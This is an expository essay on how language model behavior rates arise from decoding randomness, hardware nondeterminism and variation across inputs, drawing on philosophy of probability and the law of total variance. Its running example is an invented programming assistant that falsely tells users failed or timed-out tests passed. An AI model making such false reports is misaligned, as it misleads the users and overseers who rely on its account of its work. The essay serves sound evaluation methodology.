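# Sampling randomness and input variation as sources of language model behavior rates

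## How a model's behavior is turned into a rate

A behavior rate is the percentage of a language model's test responses that a scorer marks as showing a given behavior, such as deceiving the user, refusing a request or misusing a tool. Developers and outside testers report these rates, which inform decisions about releasing a model. Each rate reflects two kinds of variation. The same model can answer the same request differently on different tries because the software that runs it usually picks words partly at random, and some requests bring out the behavior more than others.

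Many tests could not separate sampling randomness from input variation. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, observed that most evaluations took a single output per example, mainly because running and scoring models is expensive. With one response per input, nobody can tell whether the model would have behaved the same way on a second try. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained more broadly that evaluations are experiments, but the people who run them had largely ignored what other sciences know about analyzing experiments.

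### Inputs and next-token probabilities

In a hypothetical test, a developer wants to know how often a programming assistant reports that software passed its tests when the tests never finished running. The developer writes 200 inputs. An input is everything the model receives before it answers. Each one consists of a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message asking whether the tests pass, and a tool result showing that the test program timed out. The inputs differ in the software project, the wording of the error, and the user's impatience. The developer collects five responses to each input, 1,000 in all.

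Every response starts from the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that stay the same throughout the test. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The weights turn the sequence of input tokens into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, illustrates this with a toy example of a customer-service agent that has four possible next tokens. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Nothing so far is random, so the same weights, the same input and exactly the same arithmetic give the same probabilities every time.

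### From probabilities to text

The decoder is the part of the software that picks a token from these probabilities, and its rules are the decoding settings. The best known of them is temperature, a number T that divides the scores before softmax is applied. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(z_i/T), or written out in full:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

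Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used this form of the formula in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) for another purpose, training small networks to imitate large ones. They noted that T is normally 1. Higher values of T spread the probability more evenly over the tokens, and lower values concentrate it on the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that in the invented test the response always begins "The tests", and the next token is either "passed", which makes the report false, or "timed", which begins an honest report that the tests timed out. At T = 1, "passed" has a probability of 10% and "timed" has a probability of 90%, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the honest report. Dividing the scores by T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the probability of a false report falls to 1 in 82, about 1.2%. At T = 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the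 probability of a false report rises to 25%.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the false report never appears and its rate is 0%. People also call this setting temperature 0, although the formula is undefined there because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats this setting as a special case and switches to greedy or nearly greedy decoding. Lower temperature favors the most probable token, whether or not the resulting behavior is good. If "passed" had been the 90% token, T = 0.5 would have raised the rate of false reports to 98.8%, and greedy decoding would have raised it to 100%.

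Two further settings remove tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Under either setting, the decoder then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p, under the name nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had found that always seeking the most probable text made GPT-2 repeat itself, while sampling from all tokens made its text incoherent. They blamed the incoherence on the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive a good deal of probability.

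A top-p of 0.9 to 0.95 is a widely used default, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Top-p is meant to remove nonsense, but in a choice between two tokens it can remove the behavior that the tester wants to count. At T = 1, the token "timed" alone has a probability of 0.9, so a top-p of 0.9 removes "passed" entirely, whereas a top-p of 0.95 keeps it at its full 10%. The table gives the probability of a false report for several combinations, with temperature applied before top-p.

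| Setting | No top-p cut | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| T = 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces a fixed but random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. One simple method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the next number. In the invented test at T = 1, "passed" could occupy the stretch from 0 to 0.10 and "timed" the rest, so a draw of 0.07 would produce a false report. The same seed gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, gives each its own generator with the same seed, and checks that both produce the same tokens. Fixing the seed doesn't change the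 10% probability of a false report. A tester who always runs the 1,000 responses from one seed gets the same count each time, but another seed would probably have given a slightly different count.

After each choice, the decoder appends the token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. An early difference can therefore change everything after it. For a model that acts through tools, a few different tokens may lead it to look up a customer's order in one run and pass the case to a human in another.

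### Why temperature 0 can still give different texts

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same input can produce different texts on a real server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct texts from 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt. This happens because computers round most fractions and very large numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the routines on the chip divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's scores can shift slightly between runs even when the input is the same. This changes the text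 when the top two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows where two greedy answers to the same question first differed. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%; in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, and the rest of the text depended on that word.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation mostly wrong for language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives bit-for-bit identical results. Its own experiment supports the batch-size explanation. When the lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This result does not rule out other causes when a tester moves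 to different hardware or a different number of chips.

These differences are called implementation nondeterminism. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) separate them from the intentional randomness of sampling, which a tester can switch off by choosing greedy decoding. Setting a seed does not control them either, because it fixes the random draws but not the scores. They also follow a different pattern from sampling. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's next-token choices for sequences run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and each time the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths, because a given batch shape produces the same result each time. In the invented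 test, the scores of "timed" and "passed" are about 2.2 apart, so batching is very unlikely to swap their order directly, but a near-tie earlier in a longer response could lead to a different sentence.

### From labels to p(x), and from p(x) to a rate

A scorer then labels each of the 1,000 responses as 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The scorer may be a person, a second language model or a simple rule. Rules are easy to run but make crude mistakes. A rule that searches for the word "passed" would miss the false report "everything is green" and flag the honest report "none of the tests passed". Song and colleagues give a school arithmetic problem about karate classes that Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered correctly under greedy decoding but wrongly in 89% of 128 sampled responses. The greedy response reaches the right number, 4, by subtracting a price of six dollars from ten and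 calling the remainder classes. A scorer that checks only the final number would count this as a success, unlike one that reads the reasoning.

If the scorer marks 100 of the 1,000 responses as false reports, the measured behavior rate is 10%. That is simply the average of the labels. To see what it estimates, one has to go back to the single input. Let p(x) be the probability that one response to input x shows the behavior, with the weights and decoding settings fixed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability and define it as the expected value of a yes-or-no label over the responses that the model can produce:

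p(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) B(y)

Here y runs over all possible responses, P(y | x) is the probability of getting response y to input x, and B(y) is the scorer's label. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In the two-token example, only one term contributes to the sum, the 10% for "passed". Real responses can state the same falsehood in too many ways to add up. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different continuations of only 20 tokens. Testers therefore usually estimate p(x) by running the same input many times and counting. This can reveal behavior that a single try would miss. Jones and colleagues found many inputs with a p(x) below 1% but above zero, including requests for dangerous information that the model refuses on most tries.

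The behavior rate is the average of p(x) over an input distribution, the population of inputs, with their frequencies, that the test set is meant to stand for. Miller builds his statistics on the same idea, treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Write w for the weights, d for the decoding settings and D for the input distribution, where D(x) is the frequency of input x. Then

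R(w, d, D) = Σ_x D(x) p(x; w, d)

The rate has three arguments, and changing any of them can change it. Further training changes w. The table above shows the effect of d, where the probability ranges from 0% to 25% for the same input and weights. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature.

To see how D affects the rate, suppose that p(x) is 2% when the user is patient and 34% when the user is pressing for a release. If a quarter of the inputs come from pressing users, the rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. If half do, the rate is 18%, even though p(x) has not changed for any input. The formula also assumes a fixed scorer, set of tools and scaffold (the program that passes text between the model and its tools), and changing any of these can change the rate too.

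A rate of 10% alone doesn't show where the variation among the responses came from. All 200 inputs might have a p(x) of 10%, or 20 might produce a false report every time and the other 180 never. With one response per input, both cases would yield about 20 false reports. Sampling five responses per input would distinguish them. In the uniform case, about 82 inputs would produce at least one false report, and most of those would produce only one. In the divided case, only 20 inputs would produce any, and each would produce five. Actual tests can lie anywhere between these extremes, and a formula for the variance can measure where a given test lies.

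It is also unclear whether the 10% is a property of the weights, of the weights together with their decoding settings, or of the entire evaluation setup, including the inputs, scaffold, tools and scorer. Saying "this model deceives in 10% of responses" attributes it to the weights. Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call a model inherently random, since the same model can run with greedy decoding or with sampling, and they attribute the randomness of generation to the decoder. Joshi and colleagues hold that a language model is by nature a distribution over responses, and that reducing it to one fixed response per input hides important properties. Both groups accept that the weights determine next-token probabilities and that something else picks the token. They differ over how much of this to count as the model, and so over what a behavior rate describes.

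## What a probability belongs to: the object, its conditions or the whole experiment

Philosophers argued over a similar question long before language models existed, using dice and coins. If a die has a one-in-three probability of landing on 3 or 6, that probability might belong to the die, to the arrangement for throwing it, or only to the record of past throws. These roughly correspond to a model's weights, its evaluation setup and its test results, though all the comparisons with models are extensions of the philosophers' ideas and not claims they made.

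### Counts and tendencies

The simplest view, which John Venn developed in the nineteenth century, defines the probability of an outcome as the share of actual cases in which it occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this finite frequentism. If 100 of 1,000 responses contain a false report, then on this view 10% is the probability itself, not an estimate of it.

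Finite frequentism has odd consequences. If a fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten, a finite frequentist has to say that the probability of heads was 90%, though most people would call the run misleading. A coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0% or 100%, and for a coin that is never tossed the probability is undefined. Likewise, an input that the model answered only once would have a per-input probability p(x) of 0% or 100%. A tester who puts an error bar on a rate has already given up this view, because the error bar allows for a difference between the observed rate and the true rate.

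Some frequentists therefore defined the probability of heads as the value that the share of heads would approach if the tosses went on forever. This definition allows for misleading finite runs, but no finite number of tosses can show what the limit would be. Richard von Mises, who defended a version of this view, accepted that a single case then has no probability. He held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person.

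In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, Peirce rejected his own earlier definition of probability as the number of times an event happens divided by the number of occasions for it. He argued that probability concerns the future, and nobody can say how many times people will throw a given die, since its owner might dissolve it in nitric acid right after the first throw. He concluded that probability is the ratio that would result from an endless run of throws, whether or not the run takes place. Similarly, the rate measured in tests of a language model is still an estimate even if the developer deletes the model afterward.

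Peirce called this tendency the die's "would-be" and compared it to a person's habit. The die has its would-be even while it lies in a drawer, just as someone can have a habit of taking walks while sitting at a desk. Later philosophers called such tendencies propensities.

### The die or the throw

Peirce's would-be belongs to the die, although it appears only when someone throws the die from a dice box. Karl Popper's propensity theory, which he put forward in papers of 1957 and 1959, assigns the propensity to the whole arrangement for throwing. Coin tossing gives a reason to do this. A person who flips a fair coin gets heads about half the time, but a machine that launched the same coin with exactly the same speed and spin each time could get heads nearly every time. The coin is the same in both cases, so the way of tossing it must contribute to the probability.

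Quantum mechanics motivated Popper's propensity theory, because physicists there give probabilities for single events, such as a probability of one half that a particular radium atom decays within 1,600 years. In a 1990 book he still described propensities broadly, as properties of the whole physical situation and sometimes of the way it changes.

In *The Matter of Chance*, Mellor (1971) distinguishes propensity from chance, which Peirce and Popper each treated as one thing. A propensity, such as a coin's bias, is a property of the object, and it is displayed as a chance, such as a 60% chance of heads, which is a property of the toss. A biased coin is still biased while it sits in a pocket, but the 60% chance exists only when someone tosses it. Mellor can therefore agree with Peirce that the coin has a lasting tendency, while assigning the probability to the toss.

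Suárez (2004), in *On Quantum Propensities*, makes a similar distinction in physics. Peter Milne and Neal Grossman had argued that Popper's propensity theory fails for quantum mechanics. One of their objections used the two-slit experiment, in which the pattern particles form with both slits open is not the sum of the patterns they form with each slit open alone. Suárez answers with a different propensity theory. On his theory, a quantum system has its propensity whatever experiment is used to test it, but how the propensity shows itself depends on the experiment.

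Suárez later gave a more general reason for distinguishing propensities from probabilities. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* (2014) disputes what it calls the identity thesis, the claim that propensities are objective probabilities, on the basis of an argument that Paul Humphreys published in 1985. Bayes' theorem lets us reverse a conditional probability. For example, we can calculate the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick from how often sick patients test positive, how often all patients test positive, and how common the illness is. Propensities, or tendencies, do not reverse in this way. A sick patient tends to produce a positive result, but a positive result has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, because the illness came first.

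The invented test of a programming assistant has the same feature. When a quarter of the inputs came from users pressing for a release, who received false reports 34% of the time, the overall rate was 10%. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a given false report went to a pressing user:

(0.25 × 34%) / 10% = 85%

This probability is correct, but it is not a tendency of the model, which has no influence over who writes to it. If half of the inputs came from pressing users, the figure would rise to about 94% without any change in the model. A tester who announced that the assistant "directs 85% of its false reports at impatient people" would be attributing a fact about the test set to the model.

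Suárez concludes that a propensity is a property of an object that explains its probabilities but is not identical to them. *Propensities and pragmatism* presents this as a return to Peirce.

### Single results and long runs

Propensity theorists also disagree about what a propensity is a tendency to produce. Ronald Giere argued in 1973 that it is a tendency to produce a particular result on a single occasion. Donald Gillies prefers a long-run theory, in which repeatable conditions tend to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions. Popper's view is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies his early papers as a long-run theory and his 1990 book as a single-case theory, whereas *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* attributes both ideas to the papers of 1957 and 1959.

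In a single-case theory, a model given an input with a p(x) of 10% has a weak tendency to give a false report each time it answers, and 10% is the strength of that tendency. In a long-run theory, 10% is the frequency of false reports that the same conditions tend to produce over many runs. The conditions have a strong tendency to produce about 100 false reports in 1,000 runs, and if the draws are independent, there is a 97% probability that the count falls between 80 and 120.

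Gillies objects that nobody can test a claim about the probability of a single case. A patient's death does not show whether the probability of dying was 20% or 80%. Gillies's own theory requires repeatable, stable conditions. The laws of large numbers, which link probabilities to long-run frequencies, usually assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability. For many everyday events, people can only hope that these assumptions are true.

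Language models meet these demands unusually well. A tester can send the same input to the same weights a thousand times, with a fresh seed each time. A tester with access to the weights can also calculate the next token's probability before sampling it. In the two-token example of the false report, the softmax calculation gives the 10% for "passed" without any counting of outputs. Gillies's complaint therefore has less force for a single token than for a patient's death, provided the random number generator works as intended.

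The advantage shrinks for whole responses, since there are too many possible responses to add up their probabilities and the tester has to go back to counting. It shrinks further when the tester uses a model over the internet, because the company running the model may update it halfway through the test. The thousand runs then do not share the same conditions, and the count mixes two different probabilities.

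### The case for the weights

Someone who says that a model deceives users in 10% of its responses treats the rate as a property of the model, as Peirce treated the would-be of the die. The best argument for this is that training shapes one distribution. Training normally adjusts the weights using the probabilities that softmax gives at a temperature of 1, and sampling at that temperature, with no top-p or top-k cut, reproduces them. On this view, these are the model's own probabilities, and any other decoding setting distorts them. The view also fits how people handle models. Developers store, copy and release weights, and copies on different computers give nearly the same probabilities.

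But the probability changes with the temperature. The 10% probability of a false report at T = 1 became 1.2% at T = 0.5 and 25% at T = 2. The latter two figures are not artifacts, because people don't necessarily use T = 1, even though it has a special role in training. If a company runs the assistant at T = 0.5, its false report rate is 1.2%, and the 10% figure would mislead it.

The company could not always correct the figure, either. Suppose a second model also gives "passed" a probability of 10% at T = 1, but divides the other 90% equally among nine words that each begin an honest report. All ten words then have the same score, and dividing equal scores by any temperature leaves them equal, so this model gives a false report 10% of the time at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. The two models have the same rate at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 the second model's rate is about eight times the first's.

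A model's weights assign probabilities to the next token only after the model has received some text. Even someone who accepts T = 1 as the proper temperature therefore has to choose the inputs before reporting a rate.

### The case for the weights with their decoding settings

Including the decoding settings removes the ambiguity about temperature. Once the weights and settings are fixed, each input has one p(x) under a given scorer, apart from small differences caused by hardware and batching. This is the most useful number for someone about to send that particular input, and another tester can easily check it by repeating the input and counting how often the behavior occurs. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial on AI agents gives this position some support, because it attributes the randomness of generation to the decoder, which this position treats as part of the object that has the probability.

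The weakness appears when the tester wants one figure for the whole test. That figure can be 10% or 18% depending on the share of users who press the model, and the weights and decoder do not determine which share to use.

It is hard to choose the mixture neutrally. Giving every possible input equal weight would not produce a useful rate, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. Weighting inputs by how often real users send them would produce a meaningful rate, but one that depends partly on the users. It could rise during a week of deadlines even if the model and its settings stayed the same.

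A defender of this position can report separate rates of 2% for patient users and 34% for pressing ones instead of an overall rate of 10%. This is more informative and is probably the best reply, but the defender then concedes that the 10% figure does not belong to the weights and decoder alone.

### The case for the whole setup

Applied to a model, Popper's answer is that the rate belongs to the entire evaluation setup, from the weights to the scorer. This description has the advantage of including everything known to change the rate. For example, two testers could use the same model and inputs and agree about what the model wrote, but report 7% and 12% because they used different scorers. The two figures do not conflict if each belongs to a whole setup.

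If a rate is a property of the whole setup, every change to the setup creates a new property. A tester who corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt has, strictly speaking, built a different setup, and the old 10% does not apply to it. Yet people run tests to learn about situations outside the test. Similar setups may have similar propensities, and experimenters in every science rely on something like this, but someone has to show which changes leave the rate about the same. Correcting a spelling mistake may do nothing, while adding one sentence about a deadline may multiply the rate. A tester therefore needs a separate argument, beyond the definition, to apply a measured rate to new inputs.

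Popper's theory also requires a repeatable experiment, so testers must decide what counts as the same experiment. They usually treat the system prompt as part of it and ignore the time of day. They cannot include the seed, because fixing the seed would leave no random draw for a probability to describe. What belongs to the "whole" setup is therefore partly the tester's choice, and another tester could reasonably choose differently.

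### One response in two test sets

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek asks what his probability of living to 80 is. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 differs among these groups. A frequentist can give him one probability as a man and another as a non-smoker, but not one that is independent of the group chosen. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

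A language model's response can be assigned different probabilities depending on which test set is used to estimate them. Suppose a model gives a false report in 10% of its responses on a set of conversations in which a tool fails, and in 25% on a set of conversations with impatient users, which cover many different tasks. Both testers counted correctly. One conversation, in which a hurried user asks about a test program that timed out, belongs to both sets, and the model tells this user that the tests passed. The probability of this false report was 10% judging by the first set and 25% judging by the second.

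One could narrow the class to conversations with a failed tool and an impatient user, and then to those that also involve the same programming language. Each step is likely to change the rate, and continuing eventually leaves only this one conversation. We can't rerun a person's life to measure a rate for a single case, but we can sample a model's response to the same conversation a thousand times. If 340 of these responses contain a false report, p(x) for the conversation is about 34%, whichever test set it came from.

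Repeated sampling therefore solves the problem for a single known input. It can't establish whether the model's overall rate is 10% or 25%, since each figure is correct for its own test set. It also doesn't help with a conversation that nobody has run yet, because that conversation belongs to many classes with different rates.

Even p(x) depends on which conditions are held fixed. A false report has a probability of 34% before the first word of the response, but it is certain once the response has begun "The tests passed". To calculate p(x), a tester fixes everything that comes before the random draws and lets the draws vary. This choice is reasonable because it matches what a tester can control and what a user faces when sending the message.

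Some classes are too mixed for their rate to mean much. Hájek puts himself in a group with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that he has a 50% probability of being that short. A test set that combined recipe requests, legal questions and failed software tests could yield a deception rate that is correct for the whole set but is little guide to the rate for any of the three.

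### Giving the weights a function instead of a number

The arguments so far suggest a way to combine the three positions. The weights w determine a function that takes decoding settings d and an input x and returns a probability. This function is the term p(x; w, d) in the formula for the behavior rate. A tester gets a behavior rate by choosing the settings, applying the function to many inputs and averaging the results, so the same weights can have different rates.

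This resembles Mellor's and Suárez's accounts, although neither philosopher proposes such a function for language models. The weights correspond to the coin, which keeps its bias whether or not anyone tosses it. The value p(x) corresponds to the chance of an outcome on a particular toss, and the response corresponds to the side the coin lands on.

This view answers the temperature objection well. The rates of 1.2%, 10% and 25% are values of one function at three temperatures, so the change in rate does not mean that the model has changed. On this view, the two models with the same rate at T = 1 are different because their functions have different values at other temperatures. Changes in the mixture of users are not a problem for the view either, since they affect only the input distribution.

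The scorer is harder to fit in, because the weights and decoding settings determine how probable each response is but not whether it counts as deception. The function therefore needs the scorer as a further input. If the model works through tools, the function also needs the tools and the scaffold, because the model's next step depends on what a search engine or test program returns. With these inputs added, the function covers everything Popper would include in the experiment. All that remains of Peirce's position is that the weights stay the same while the other inputs vary.

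Philosophers have also accused propensity theories of being empty. Christopher Hitchcock complains that calling a property of a coin-tossing arrangement a propensity does little to show what the property is. Elliott Sober compares such accounts to that of Molière's doctor, who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". According to the paper on Popper, propensity cannot explain probability if we can only say what a propensity is by referring to probability.

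The complaint has some force against the claim that a model deceives "because it has a propensity to deceive". It has less force against an explanation that cites the function, because the software computes the function one token at a time and anyone with the weights can inspect the steps. The calculation shows how the weights lead to a 10% probability for "passed", though it doesn't explain why training produced those weights. It also doesn't settle what probability is. The random number generator still has to turn the 10% into draws, and Giere and Gillies would describe those draws differently.

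A more practical limit is that one rate is very little information about the function. Suppose another model gives false reports 10% of the time, whether users are patient or pressing. If a quarter of the inputs come from pressing users, this model and the one in the invented test both have a rate of 10%. If half do, this model's rate stays at 10% while the other's rises to 18%. A tester who used only the first mixture could not tell the models apart.

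The function view fits these cases better than the other three positions do, but it does not justify the sentence "this model deceives in 10% of responses". The function is a property of the weights, but the 10% also depends on choices about settings, inputs and scoring that the sentence leaves out. The view also does not determine which choices to make. That depends on what someone wants to know, which is not a property of the model. For example, someone who cares about impatient users has a reason to look at the 34%.

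### A propensity that is not a rate

Researchers who evaluate AI systems also use the word "propensity", usually for a systematic tendency and without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define it precisely in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They object to the common practice of reducing a tendency to one figure, because that figure depends on the mix of situations in the test. Their alternative comes from item response theory, a method psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

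Each model gets a position, θ, on a scale for a tendency such as risk aversion. Each question gets an interval on the same scale, and a model is likely to choose the right answer if its θ lies inside the interval. One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is the best. An overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The interval for this question runs from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more caution. The probability of a right answer is

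P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first σ is small when the model is too reckless for the question, and the second is small when it is too cautious. The number a, which is larger for narrow intervals, sets how sharply P falls at the ends. The factor A rescales the result so that P is 1 in the middle of the interval, and P is then about 0.5 at either end.

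With a basic steepness of 1, a model at θ = 0 would answer the money question correctly about 90% of the time, and a more cautious model at θ = 2 only about 17% of the time. On a question whose interval ran from −3 to 5, the cautious model would be right about 99% of the time. The same θ can therefore give very different success rates on different questions, so a tester needs to know the question to convert θ into a probability.

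To estimate θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and giving answers beyond what one knows. GPT-4.1 assigned the intervals using written rubrics. The researchers then looked for the θ that made a model's right and wrong answers most probable. They did this for twelve models, running each with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that ranged from a strong push one way, through neutral, to a strong push the other way.

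The system prompts usually changed θ a lot. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9, although one Qwen 3 model reached only 0.41 on risk. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

Each system prompt gets its own θ, so θ belongs to the weights and the system prompt together rather than to the weights alone. It does not belong to the whole setup, because the formula keeps the demands of the questions separate from the position of the model. This is closest to the view that a probability belongs to the weights with their decoding settings, except that the system prompt, which is part of the input, is counted as part of the model. The formula has no term for temperature, so a θ measured at one temperature might not hold at another. The method also resembles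 the function view in form, because it combines a value for the model with a description of the question to produce a probability.

The paper treats the result without a system prompt as the model's default propensity. This is similar to treating T = 1 as a model's own temperature, and it faces a similar objection, since a company that adds its own system prompt is not using the default.

If θ is a lasting property of a model under given conditions, it should help to predict answers to questions from other sources. The paper's abstract claims that propensities estimated on one benchmark do predict behavior on held-out tasks. The main evidence comes from classifiers that predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers received only the abilities that each question required, while others also received the propensity demands. Performance was measured by AUROC, the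 probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. When the classifiers were trained on five of six existing benchmarks and tested on the remaining one, the added information raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, a small but statistically significant gain. When training and test questions came from the same six benchmarks, there was no significant gain. Because the classifiers used descriptions of the questions and not the fitted θ, the gain is better evidence that such descriptions help to predict answers than that a θ measured on one set of questions holds on another.

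## How variation splits into a sampling part and an input part

To find out whether a 10% behavior rate is spread over all inputs or concentrated in a few, a tester can split the variance of the labels, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If the mean rate is m, a share m of the labels are 1s and lie at a distance of 1 − m from the mean, and the remaining share, 1 − m, are 0s and lie at a distance of m. The variance is therefore

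m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m² = m(1 − m)

For a behavior with a rate of 10%, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, regardless of the inputs. Models with the same rate can differ only in how much of this variance comes from sampling and how much from differences between inputs.

### The law of total variance

Each label results from two random steps. The tester draws an input x from the input distribution, and the decoder then draws a response to it. For a given x, the label is 1 with probability p(x), so its variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)). The average of this quantity over all inputs is the sampling variance. The variance of p(x) itself, from one input to another, is the input variance. According to the law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, the two add up to the variance of the labels:

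m(1 − m) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

Here E is the average over the input distribution. For yes/no labels, the input variance equals E[p(x)²] − m², because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The sampling variance equals m − E[p(x)²], because the average of p(x) is m. Adding the two cancels E[p(x)²] and leaves m − m². So at a fixed rate, anything that lowers the sampling variance must raise the input variance by the same amount.

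Miller brought this split to language model tests in 2024, writing the score on a question as s = x + ε. Here x is the model's average score on the question, not the input, and ε is the random remainder. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the paper, describes x as the average the model would reach if asked the same question infinitely many times. Later papers use the same split under other names. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, credits Miller and calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, call them between-query and within-query variance.

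### Three models with the same rate

Suppose three models each show a behavior in 10% of responses. Model A has p(x) = 0.1 on every input. Model B has p(x) = 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Model C has p(x) = 0.5 on 20% of inputs and 0 on the rest.

For model C, p(x)(1 − p(x)) is 0.25 on a fifth of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, so its average, the sampling variance, is 0.05. The average of p(x)² is also 0.05, and subtracting m² = 0.01 gives an input variance of 0.04. The same steps give the figures for the other two models.

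| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Sampling variance | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the behavior appears at least once in ten tries on one random input | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that a second try repeats the behavior after a first try showed it | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who sends one random input to model A ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing the behavior, since the chance of avoiding it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With model B, resending the input makes no difference. If the ten tries used ten different random inputs, the chance of seeing the behavior would be about 65% for all three models.

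A test with one response per input cannot tell these three models apart. For a randomly drawn input, the chance that the label is 1 is the average of p(x), which is 0.1 for each model. If the tester draws the inputs independently, the labels are also independent, so a hundred labels from any of the models behave like a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Each model has a 13% chance of showing the behavior exactly ten times, and the chance of any other count is also the same for all three. Testing more inputs would not help, because the label probabilities would still be identical across the models.

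A second response to each input is enough to reveal a difference. The table shows what a tester could expect from 100 inputs with two responses each.

| Number of inputs where | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| both responses show the behavior | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| exactly one does | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| neither does | 81 | 90 | 85 |

Two responses to an input disagree with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), so on average the share of inputs whose two responses disagree is twice the sampling variance.

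*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, makes a related point about tests that compare several models on the same questions. One response per question from each model reveals something about the inputs, because a question that most of the models get wrong stands out. But one response cannot show whether a model that got a question wrong has a lasting weakness on it or was unlucky.

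### What repetition can and cannot reduce

If a tester draws N inputs and collects K responses to each, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √( (Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/K) / N )

The standard error is the standard deviation that the measured rate would have if the tester repeated the whole test many times with freshly drawn inputs. Drawing K responses per input divides only the sampling variance by K. Averaging those responses brings the result for an input closer to that input's p(x), but it doesn't change how much p(x) varies between inputs. Reducing the error from that variation requires more inputs.

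| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, 1 response each | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 100 inputs, 10 responses each | 0.0095 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
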